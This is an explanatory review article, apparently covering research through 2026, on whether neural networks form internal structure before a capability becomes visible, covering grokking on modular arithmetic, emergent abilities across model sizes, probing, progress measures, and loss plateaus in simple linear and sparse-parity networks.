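# Whether a neural network's internal structure forms before its capabilities show, and what warns of a sudden gain

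## What is compared when structure is said to come before skill

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers through many thousands of small corrections, and the network gains its skills in the process. Most skills improve gradually, but some seem to arrive suddenly, when a network that has done no better than guessing for most of its training starts to answer correctly within a comparatively short stretch. Researchers have sometimes found structure related to the skill inside such networks while their scores were still flat. Others reply that the jump results from how the skill is scored, or that internal structure and performance change at the same time. The dispute matters in practice because an internal change that reliably came first could serve as a warning.

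### Training and its measurements

Division modulo 97 is a small task that recurs in this literature. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock face with 97 hours, so every result is a whole number from 0 to 96. One divided by two is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. Excluding division by zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the problems (the training set) and tested it on the other half (the validation set). The network received each number as a symbol that didn't indicate its size, so it could solve the unseen problems only by learning how the symbols relate to one another.

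At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples and gives every possible answer a probability. The training procedure then computes the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the right answer shrinks, and shifts all the parameters slightly in a direction that should lower it. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of problems on which the right answer gets the highest probability. The loss can therefore fall while accuracy stays the same. For example, if the right answer's probability rises from one in a thousand to one in three while a wrong answer stays at two in five, the loss falls a good deal, but accuracy doesn't change because the wrong answer is still the most probable.

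A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can run a test devised after step 100,000 on the model as it was at step 5,000. Much of the evidence on language models comes from Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate checkpoints. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights. Runs that differ only in their seed may acquire a skill at different steps, and some may never acquire it, so an order of events seen in a single run is weak evidence until it is found in other runs.

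Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token (a word, part of a word or symbol) into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then adds to those numbers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the network's weights are fixed once training stops. Components called attention heads move information from some positions in the text to others. A circuit is a set of heads and other components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known examples in language models involve induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. If A B C has appeared and the text now ends in A B, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict C next.

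The most common tool for finding this kind of structure is the linear probe, a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train on the model's activations to predict something of interest, such as the correct answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of work on network internals, that a representation can hold information that later layers never use, and that a flexible enough probe can score well on noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and compare its score with that of the probe trained on the real ones.

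### Grokking

Power and colleagues gave the name grokking to generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training examples. For example, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 in the ordinary way, as a baseline for a new training method. The network reached 99% accuracy on its training problems in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and passed 99% only after about 79,000. For most of that time, anyone who saw only the two accuracy curves would have concluded that the network had memorised a table of answers and would not improve.

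The original demonstration was more extreme. Power and colleagues ran it without weight decay, a standard technique that steadily shrinks the weights, to show how late generalisation can begin. The network fitted its training problems in fewer than 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on unseen problems, and it showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000. The loss on the unseen problems rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, so replacing accuracy with this finer score would not have revealed steady progress.

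The length of the delay depends on the task, data and settings, so a figure like 79,000 steps applies to only one combination of them. Power and colleagues typically saw the delay when the training set was close to the smallest that let the network generalise within the allowed number of steps. With more data, the two accuracy curves ran closer together. Power and colleagues also varied the share of all problems used for training on a related task, composing rearrangements of five objects. When that share was around 25 to 30%, cutting it by one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. Barez and colleagues add that language-model training differs from these experiments in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative results apply there.

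The long plateau makes grokking useful for studying whether structure comes before skill. Sheppard and colleagues mapped how individual units of their network responded to every pair of operands, and found blurred, partial versions of the final solution's regular patterns well before the jump. This agrees with what Nanda and colleagues reported for modular addition in 2023.

### Training time and model size

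A gain can also be sudden in a second sense, across many models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Each point in the paper's plots is a separate model, and the horizontal axis is the computation used to train it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

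Wei and colleagues acknowledged the objection that a score that gives credit only for a wholly correct answer can hide steady improvement on parts of the answer. On six of their tasks, the loss improved among small models whose accuracy was flat. They considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues developed the objection into a full rival account.

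A jump in ability across model sizes does not show how any single model learned during training. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, for example, may have learned arithmetic gradually. Grokking is a jump over training time in a network whose size stays fixed. "Before" also means something different in the two cases. An earlier checkpoint is the same network at an earlier stage of training, and its weights develop into the later ones. A smaller model is a different network that never becomes the larger one, so structure found in it is at best a hint about what training tends to produce. The evidence about order comes mainly from comparisons over training time, while much of the public worry about surprise concerns the next, larger model.

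### Four events that the word "structure" can hide

Even within one training run, the claim that structure came first can describe at least four different situations, and each needs its own test.

One kind of structure is decodable task information, meaning that a probe can recover the right answer from the activations at a checkpoint where the model still gets it wrong. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) found this in small transformers learning tasks such as addition and multiplication. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports a weak form of it in a different type of network, which reasons by applying the same layers repeatedly, but states that such observations do not identify what computation the training produced.

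A working circuit, meaning a set of weights that computes the answer, is a stronger finding. Showing that one exists requires intervening in the network, for instance by disabling components or swapping their activations between inputs, to see whether the output changes as predicted. A circuit can work without determining the network's output. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as a process in which the general solution develops while the network still relies on memorised answers.

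Another point to compare is when researchers can first draw the skill out by altering activations, using unusual inputs or training the network a little further (fine-tuning). In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Adding or subtracting the internal component for a colour or size produced the right picture from about training step 6,000. With ordinary prompting, some runs produced it at around step 8,000 and others never did. Park and colleagues use cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a concrete situation. Fine-tuning is the hardest of these methods to interpret, because it is itself training and may install part of the skill it appears to uncover.

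The last thing compared is behavioural capability, which is what most people mean by a skill. A model has this capability if it does the task when given it in the ordinary way, as measured by a score on its outputs. The capability's onset is the training step at which a chosen measure first crosses a chosen threshold, so the onset depends on both choices. Billa required at least 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. Defining onset as the midpoint of the rise in the probability of the right answer would have put it 3 to 15 times earlier, when accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%.

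These events can happen at very different points in training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured several of them at eight checkpoints in each of six Pythia models, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes scored at least 0.99 from step 1,000 at every model size. The largest model's own answers scored 0.52 at first and reached 0.91 only at the final checkpoint. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found had no more effect than a random push in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Because the probes were already near their ceiling at the earliest checkpoint tested, the experiment cannot show when the information became decodable. The push was also deliberately the simplest available and was applied at a single site, so its failure does not rule out that other interventions would work.

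Successful interventions also need careful interpretation. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a list of pairings, some distracting text and then a question about one pairing. At step 8,000, a model with 1.4 billion parameters failed 298 trials. Pushing its activations towards the correct answer repaired 239 of these failures, while pushing them towards whatever answer a probe had decoded repaired 56. The 239 repairs show that the later layers respond to a push, but not that the model held the answer, because the experimenters supplied it. In a separate test of timing, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no detectable lag between the onset of decodability and the onset of correct output. But the probe again beat its baseline at the first checkpoint, so the true onset of decodability is unknown.

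The table sets out what "structure came first" asserts for each pair of events.

| Comes first | Comes later | What the claim amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Information is decodable | Unaided skill | The activations carry the answer; whether the model can use it remains open |
| Information is decodable | Working circuit | A representation forms before the machinery that operates on it |
| Information is decodable | Skill that researchers can draw out | Researchers can read an internal state before they can change behaviour through it |
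| Working circuit | Skill that researchers can draw out | The machinery exists, but the methods tried do not yet engage it |
| Working circuit | Unaided skill | The network can compute the answer, but something else still settles the output |
| Skill that researchers can draw out | Unaided skill | Ordinary tests understate what the model can do |

### Three views, and the use of a warning

One view is that internal structure forms before the skill becomes visible. Nanda and colleagues hold this for grokking, and Billa for tasks that are hard relative to a network's capacity. A second view, held by Schaeffer and colleagues, is that many jumps in skill come from how researchers score it, and that a measure that gives partial credit would show smooth improvement. The third is that structure and behaviour change together. Its main support comes from Hoogland and colleagues and from Cullen and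 colleagues, who tracked the local learning coefficient, which estimates a solution's effective complexity from how quickly the loss rises around it. They found that the coefficient changed with the behaviour, not before it.

These views are more compatible than the debate suggests. Billa found that the learning coefficient in his small transformers changed at the same time as their behaviour. A measure of how many dimensions the activations occupy changed before behaviour did on the hard tasks, but he could not detect a gap on the easy ones. Which view looks right may therefore depend on the task and the quantity measured.

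People want a warning because sudden gains make the usual ways of forecasting less reliable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a dangerous ability that appears unpredictably leaves less time for countermeasures. Barez and colleagues note that if a little more training can bring a new capability, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. Informed guesses have a mixed record. When GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance without the architectural changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

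An internal signal is useful as a warning if it appears some training steps before the capability does (its lead time) and seldom appears in runs where the capability never develops (false alarms). Few studies have tested a signal against these criteria. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers study the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then look for that measure in earlier checkpoints. If the skill appeared in every run examined, this method can measure lead time but cannot count false alarms.

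## How grokking networks build a solution before test scores rise

Modular addition provides the strongest evidence that structure comes first. Researchers know in detail how the finished network does the sums, so they can look for the same mechanism at earlier checkpoints. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained and analysed a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay, and used the whole training set at each step. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and it generalised to the remaining pairs after about 10,000 steps.

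### Addition on a circle

The trained network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds by rotating that point. It uses several circles at once, which differ in how far adding 1 rotates the point. Nanda and colleagues call this amount the frequency. At frequency 14, adding 1 rotates the point by 14/113 of a full turn.

For example, 50 + 70 is 120, which wraps round to 7. On this circle, 50 lies 700/113 of a turn from the start, which is six full turns plus 22/113. Likewise, 70 lies at 76/113. Adding these turns gives 98/113, which is the position of 7, since 7 × 14 is 98.

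The network represents each point by its cosine and sine. If w stands for 2π × 14/113, the numbers a and b enter as cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The layers that follow combine them according to two textbook identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for every candidate answer c, which measures how close the point for c is to the point for the sum. The cosine equals 1, its maximum, only when c is the right answer.

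A single circle doesn't separate the answers well. The wrong answer 15 is eight more than the correct answer, 7. At frequency 14, that difference is 112/113 of a turn, so 15 lands almost on the same point as 7 and scores 0.998, against 1 for 7. At frequency 35, 15 lands nearly opposite 7 and scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only about 1.4.

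Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, because regular waves in its weights would not prove that it relies on them. The results are good evidence of a working circuit. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Networks trained from four other seeds used the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies.

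### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues turned these deletions into two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while the visible score is flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies contribute to the output, and it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when everything except those five frequencies contributes. Removing the five frequencies greatly raises the loss if the network depends on the circuit, but barely raises it if the network relies on memorised answers, which are spread over all the frequencies.

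| Phase | Steps | Loss on unseen problems | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat and high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network's answers to the training problems stayed correct and its loss on them stayed flat. The rise in excluded loss shows that it was relying less on memorization and more on the circuit to produce those answers.

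Accuracy on unseen problems rises late because the network's output is the sum of what memorisation and the circuit contribute. On a training problem, both favour the same answer. On an unseen problem, the network has no memorised answer, so memorisation adds noise that at first outweighs the circuit's signal. Nanda and colleagues checked this by computing accuracy from the five frequencies alone. Removing the noise this way improved accuracy before the network had removed it itself.

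Once the circuit works well, the memorised solution becomes unnecessary, and weight decay gradually removes it because the circuit solves the training problems with smaller weights. Barez and colleagues report further support for this picture of two competing solutions. The picture also led researchers to predict, and then find, "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples.

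But the circuit was still developing when the score jumped. Restricted loss kept falling throughout the cleanup, and the weights concentrated on a few frequencies much faster than they had before. At step 9,400, the network had a version of the solution that worked once the noise was gone, and later training improved it.

Both measures also require the finished network, because the five frequencies come from it and differ from seed to seed. Nanda and colleagues tried a variant that doesn't need them. It calculates excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest value, and they describe the resulting curves as broadly similar. But this variant still requires knowing beforehand that the solution will consist of waves. The curves also don't show when the jump will come. Memorisation ended at around step 1,400 in all five seeds, but the later phases came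 at different times, and Nanda and colleagues state that they cannot predict the timing in advance.

The long plateau also depends on scarce data, as Power and colleagues had found. A memorised solution can hide a general one only if the network sees few enough examples to memorise. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised at once. With 10% or 20%, it did not generalise within 40,000 steps. On ordinary five-digit addition with new problems at every step, the training and test losses fell together, but the delay appeared when they limited the network to 700 examples.

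### How long the cleanup takes

If weight decay removes the memorised solution, it ought also to set the length of the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula from this idea. Let η be the learning rate, which scales every correction to the weights, and λ the strength of weight decay. Let S be the sum of the squared weights. The delay is then roughly proportional to

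(1 / ηλ) × log(S after memorising / S after generalising)

Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each training step, so the delay before test scores rise depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the size of the memorised weights and the size of the final ones. Doubling the weight decay halves the delay, while doubling the ratio adds a constant amount to it. In 293 runs, the predicted dependence on weight decay accounted for 97% of the variation in the delay, and the predicted dependence on learning rate accounted for 92%. On another task, where the final weights were larger than the memorised ones, none of 15 runs showed a delay, as the theory predicts.

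This fits the cleanup phase, but it can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues saw generalisation without any weight decay. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, a network without weight decay or comparable regularisation did not grok, and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests it never formed the circuit. Weight decay therefore seems to help build the general solution as well as clear away the memorised one. We can't tell from the size of the weights alone how much of the delay is spent on each.

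### A slow encoder and a fast readout

Dividing the network in two is a more general way to track how the solution forms. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) treat everything before the last layer as an encoder, which turns a problem into an internal representation, and the last layer as a readout, which turns that representation into scores for the possible answers. They tracked both parts on modular addition, on composing rearrangements of five objects, and on sparse parity, where the answer depends on three unknown positions in a string of 40.

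Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. The representations of all problems with the same answer form a cloud of points. If the clouds lie well apart, flat boundaries can separate them even after a random projection onto far fewer dimensions, much as well-separated objects cast separate shadows. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds remain separable in at least half of random projections. A lower value means the answers are more robustly separated. The measure requires no knowledge of waves or any other feature of the solution, so the same calculation works for all three tasks.

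Chou and colleagues tested an earlier theory that the encoder stays almost fixed during the plateau and starts to reorganise when grokking begins. If so, the critical dimension should stay level and then drop at onset. Instead, it declined gradually from early in training. Depending on the task and the type of network, about 20 to 80% of the total fall came before onset on training problems, compared with only about 5 to 50% on unseen problems.

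The range for unseen problems is more informative, because the question is what the network can do with problems it has not met. The encoder made real progress during the plateau, but this range means that half or more of its improvement, and in some cases nearly all of it, was still to come when the score began to rise.

The readout adapted much faster than the encoder, fitting the training examples before the encoder could represent unseen ones well enough. Chou and colleagues compared how well the representations of training problems and of unseen problems would steer the last layer towards right answers. The training problems' advantage was typically greatest after the network had fitted them and before grokking began, and it faded as the network generalised. The advantage was substantially smaller in comparable runs without grokking.

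Nanda and colleagues attribute the late jump to the removal of a memorised solution, while Chou and colleagues attribute it to an encoder that catches up with its readout. Both processes could occur in the same network. If the leftover memorised solution is the main obstacle, the network might already hold a nearly adequate general solution during the plateau, whereas less of one would exist if the encoder is the obstacle. The critical dimension alone can't show which obstacle matters more, because it measures how well the answers separate and doesn't identify the computation that separates them.

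Delayed generalisation doesn't always mean that a network is building anything useful. Chou and colleagues re-examined a reported case of grokking on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The original researchers had enlarged the starting weights more than fourfold and used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. During the plateau before the jump, the critical dimension rose and linear probes became less accurate, so the representation was getting worse. The network reached about 80% accuracy, while a much simpler method reaches about 98% on the same task. With standard training, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared.

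### Injecting the structure

All of this evidence is observational, so some other change could be driving both the improvement in structure and the later rise in score. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, pushed a chosen structure into a network and timed how long it took to grok. The network closely followed that of Nanda and colleagues and was trained on addition modulo 97 for up to 50,000 steps per run.

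Howe added a term to the loss that rewards the network for representing problems in the same group similarly and problems in different groups differently, and varied only the grouping. The correct grouping put problems with the same sum together, such as 1 + 5 and 2 + 4. A wrong but orderly grouping put problems together if their two numbers had the same difference, such as 5 + 1 and 6 + 2. A random grouping had groups of the same sizes as the correct one but followed no rule.

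| Training condition | Runs that generalised | Earliest step at which a run did so |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| Grouped by sum (correct) | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Grouped by difference (wrong but orderly) | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Grouped at random | 0 of 20 | None |

Equally strong pressure towards different structures had very different effects, which is the main evidence that the structure itself matters. The random grouping is not an entirely fair comparison, because a network can satisfy it only by memorising. At the highest strength, it even delayed the fitting of the training problems to between 10,000 and 15,000 steps. Grouping by difference is a better control, because subtraction needs the same waves as addition and combines them with one sign changed. Networks trained with that grouping still generalised, but the typical run took about 25% longer than ordinary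 training from the same seed. In a companion study, Howe grouped by the size of the numbers, which is orderly but which waves cannot express, and only 1 of 15 runs generalised.

Supplying the correct grouping sped up some runs but made success less certain. The fastest run was 2.75 times as fast as its baseline, ordinary training from the same seed. At the strongest setting, six of ten runs beat their baselines, but two failed to generalise in time, which never happened with ordinary training. At the two weaker settings, the typical run was slower than its baseline.

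Howe attributes the failures to a side effect of the extra term, which made the weights two to three times as large overall. When Howe imposed the same growth on ordinary training, none of 15 runs generalised. When Howe kept the correct grouping but held the weights at a fixed, small size, all ten runs succeeded, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times. That speed-up reflects both the grouping and the weight size, because earlier experiments had shown that weight size alone changes the delay. The runs with enlarged weights give stronger evidence for the role of structure, because networks with the correct grouping often generalised while ordinarily trained networks did not.

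Howe also measured structure throughout training in 95 runs. All 51 runs that generalised had first crossed a threshold on at least one of two measures: how much of the number representations lay in a few frequencies, and how strongly unseen problems clustered by answer. The thresholds were low, however. The threshold for the frequency share was 0.45, and Howe describes stalled runs that ended with a share of about 0.54 but only 28% accuracy. Some structure formed before every run that generalised did so, but runs with that structure did not always generalise within the 50,000 steps.

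Sheppard and colleagues shortened the delay without specifying the task's structure. Alongside the transformer, they trained a second network to compress its activations, and they rewarded the transformer for activations that compress well, reasoning that regular patterns are easier to compress. On division modulo 97, this cut the median number of steps to generalisation by a factor of about 12 across eight seeds. The result supports the view that the delay depends on how fast regular structure forms, though the reward may also change training in other ways.

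### Whether an encoder can be finished early

These experiments do not show how complete the structure can be while the outputs are still poor. Gomezjurado (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, made the boldest claim on this point, using a transformer with two separately trainable halves: an encoder that reads the digits of a number and a decoder that writes the digits of the answer. The task was one step of the Collatz rule, which halves an even number (80 becomes 40) and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1 (81 becomes 244). The network read and wrote numbers in base 8, and an answer counted only if every digit was right.

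By step 2,000, a linear probe on the encoder classified numbers as odd or even with 99.7% accuracy. The network's own answers were right 38% of the time at that point, and the main jump in accuracy came near step 44,000. Gomezjurado concluded that the encoder had organised the arithmetic early and that the decoder took tens of thousands of steps to learn to use it.

Swapping the halves between networks seemed to confirm this. Gomezjurado took the encoder from a fully trained network, froze its weights, and trained a new decoder on top. This network reached 70% accuracy at step 24,000 and ended at 92.4%, while a network trained from scratch reached 70% at step 66,000. The reverse, a frozen trained decoder with a new encoder, got worse as training went on. These results are averages over three seeds, and the direction was the same in each.

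In a related test, Gomezjurado froze the trained encoder, reset the decoder to its state at step 2,000 and trained only the decoder. Accuracy reached 91.9% by step 22,000 and eventually 97.6%, while joint training from scratch reached 86.1% with the same number of steps. The plateau largely disappeared, although one of the three seeds improved more slowly.

The swaps show that starting with a good encoder shortens training a lot, though the decoder still needs thousands of steps to learn to use it. They don't show that the encoder was good early on, because every transplanted encoder came from the end of training. Supporting the original conclusion would require showing that a decoder learns just as quickly from an encoder frozen at step 2,000.

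The probe result doesn't fill this gap, because in base 8 the last digit alone determines whether a number is odd or even, so the probe could succeed by reading the input. Gomezjurado later rewrote and retitled the paper, and the new version drops the claim of early structure. It reports that probes do equally well on the raw digits and on an encoder with random weights. Likewise, before a Pythia model with 160 million parameters had any training, probes on its activations could perfectly recover the last digit and the remainders after division by 2, 4 and 8.

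The later version also compares trained encoders with random ones. With 1,000 training integers, a new decoder reached 96% accuracy on a frozen trained encoder and 27% on a frozen random one, so the trained encoder had learned something useful that the probes did not detect. With 50,000 integers, the trained encoder gave no advantage. As in the modular addition experiments, the amount of data affects how much the internal structure matters to the delay.

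Gomezjurado also measured how useful the encoder was at different points in training, which is the most direct test of whether it was finished early. In the single seed tested, the encoder was not finished early, because it was still becoming more useful after the network had generalised near step 44,000.

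## Why the loss can stay flat while a network makes progress

In the grokking experiments, memorised answers hid a general solution that was still forming. Plateaus also occur in networks that see new examples at every step and so have nothing to memorise. The simplest such network has two weights, and a few lines of algebra describe its whole training run.

### A network with two weights

The network multiplies its input by a weight a, then multiplies the result by a second weight b. Its task is to return the input unchanged, which it does when ab = 1. The loss is

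L = ½(1 − ab)²

Training changes each weight at a speed equal to the slope of the loss in that direction. If t is training time, then

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight. When both are close to zero, neither moves much, even though the error is large.

Weights that start out equal stay equal, so their product s = ab is the same as a² and b². The product rule gives ds/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − ab), which simplifies to

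ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it runs out of room. Its solution gives the time the product needs to get from a starting value s₀ to a later value s:

t = ½ ln[s(1 − s₀) / (s₀(1 − s))]

Suppose both weights start at 0.001, so that s₀ is one millionth.

| Time | Product s | log₁₀ s | Loss | Fall in loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
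| 0 | 0.000001 | −6 | 0.500 | 0% |
| 2.30 | 0.0001 | −4 | 0.500 | 0.02% |
| 4.61 | 0.01 | −2 | 0.490 | 2% |
| 5.81 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.405 | 19% |
| 6.91 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 8.01 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.005 | 99% |

At time 4.61 the product s is 10,000 times its starting value, but the loss has fallen by only 2%. While s is small, the loss is almost exactly ½ − s, so it falls by about as much as s rises. When s grows a hundredfold, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the loss falls by only about 0.0001.

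The logarithm of s gives a very different picture of the same run. Dividing the logistic equation by s gives

d(ln s)/dt = 2(1 − s)

For small s, the right-hand side is almost exactly 2, and it is still 1.98 when s reaches 1%. So log s rises in a nearly straight line throughout the plateau, and s grows tenfold every 1.15 units of time. Someone who tracked log s from the start and knew that the product would approach 1 could calculate well in advance when the loss would drop.

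The starting weights set the length of the plateau. If s starts at a millionth of a millionth, it takes 13.8 units of time to reach 50%, twice as long as before. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2 units.

But this network doesn't support the view that structure comes first. The product can be calculated from the loss, since s = 1 − √(2L), so anyone who measured the loss to enough decimal places would see the same steady growth. The apparent jump comes from the scale of the plot. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar argument about scoring. In a real run, random variation between batches would probably hide a change of 0.0001.

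In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how a network learns when it has a hidden layer but only multiplies and adds. From suitable starting weights, it learns its task as a set of separate patterns, each growing along a logistic curve. A pattern that is half as strong in the data takes about twice as long to learn, so the loss can fall in a series of steps. The formula also fitted a simulated network with nonlinear units reasonably well, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the task.

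Log s rises steadily only because the network has two layers. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) give the equation for any depth in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. For four layers, without the random noise of training, it is

ds/dt = 4s√s(1 − s)

Starting from one millionth, the product now takes 342 units of time to grow tenfold. It reaches 1% at time 495, then takes less than five more units to reach 50%. For most of this plateau log s is also nearly flat while 1/√s changes steadily, so a measure that shows progress in one network can fail to show it in another.

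*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) adds memorisation to the two-weight model. One input always indicates the right label, but faintly, and the network multiplies it by two weights. Several hundred other inputs are pure noise, and each has a single weight. The noise weights adjust quickly and fit chance correlations in the training labels, so training accuracy rises early. The product of the two weights grows along a nearly logistic curve, and this growth takes longer when the useful input is fainter.

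Accuracy on unseen examples depends on how large the useful input's contribution is compared with the noise weights. When there are almost as many noise inputs as training examples, some noise weights take very long to settle. The useful input's contribution can then be almost complete while leftover noise still keeps accuracy low. In this model, unlike the plain two-weight network, part of the solution forms before accuracy reflects it.

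### Finding the inputs that matter

In the two-weight network, every step points in the right direction, and only the size of the weights is wrong. Other tasks also require the network to learn which inputs matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied this with sparse parity, one of the tasks Chou and colleagues later used to compare encoder and readout. The input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, at positions the network has to discover. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

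A nearly correct guess about the positions does no better than chance. A network that multiplied two of the right numbers and one wrong one would match the label exactly half the time. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on the task, including transformers, with new examples at every step. In almost all of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly.

The timing of the runs is evidence against the idea that training finds the right positions by chance. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, so some runs would finish almost at once, but none of a million runs finished in far fewer steps than the median. Runs with the same starting weights finished at similar times even when they saw different examples. Widening the network, which would give a random search more chances at each step, helped little once the network was already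 large. The number of steps also depended on k, whereas a blind search through the weights would take time exponential in n, whatever the value of k.

A small example shows how training finds the positions instead. A single unit receives five inputs, two of which determine the label. It outputs the weighted sum of all five if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. All five weights start at 1, so the unit is active when most of the inputs are +1. If the loss rewards agreement between the unit's output and the label, training changes each weight by the average of label × input, with cases where the unit is inactive counted as zero.

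For a relevant input, the product label × input contains that input twice. Its square is always 1, so the product equals the other relevant input, which tends to be +1 when most inputs are. For an irrelevant input, the product contains three different inputs and tends more weakly toward −1. The exact averages are 3/16 and −1/16, so the two relevant weights grow and the other three shrink from the first step, although this unit could never compute the label by itself.

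Barak and colleagues call the difference in strength between the two pushes a Fourier gap. Both averages are coefficients in a Fourier expansion, which here is a weighted sum of products of ±1 inputs. In general, the gap is between the coefficients for products of k − 1 inputs and those for products of k + 1 inputs. In the case they analyse, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so a network needs on the order of n^(k−1) examples before the gap stands out from sampling noise. Each additional relevant position multiplies that number by about n.

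The proof for standard two-layer networks requires special starting weights and very large batches. In experiments, training also worked with other starting weights and with batches as small as one example, presumably because the weak push adds up over many steps.

Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network to work out when the progress becomes visible. Its inputs are divided into k groups, each with one relevant position. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. Each relevant weight grows at a speed that depends on the others, as in the two-weight network.

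Suppose there are three groups of 1,000 inputs and every weight starts at 1. The 999 irrelevant inputs in a group add noise with a typical size of about 32, which at first drowns out the one relevant input. According to the equations, the error is still 49% after about 91% of the training time, when each relevant weight has grown elevenfold. The error then falls to zero in the remaining 9%. With larger groups, the plateau takes up an even larger share of training.

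When Barak and colleagues trained ordinary networks, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training rose gradually while loss and accuracy stayed flat. Calculating this measure doesn't require knowing which positions matter. It also behaved differently when they trained a network on noise. A study of false alarms needs this kind of comparison, but they present theirs as preliminary and set no threshold for a warning.

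The length of the plateau depends on both the network and the task. In two of the wider designs, the error fell steadily from the start. When Barak and colleagues limited the number of training examples and used weight decay, the same task produced grokking.

### Attention, repetition and hidden features

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) examined the plateau in small transformers. In their main example, the network reads 16 numbers and outputs 16 more. The first output should copy the first input, and each later output should be the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17. This network also saw new examples at every training step.

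The attention head must attend to the right two positions to produce a sum. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on those positions, which rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. This share increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved.

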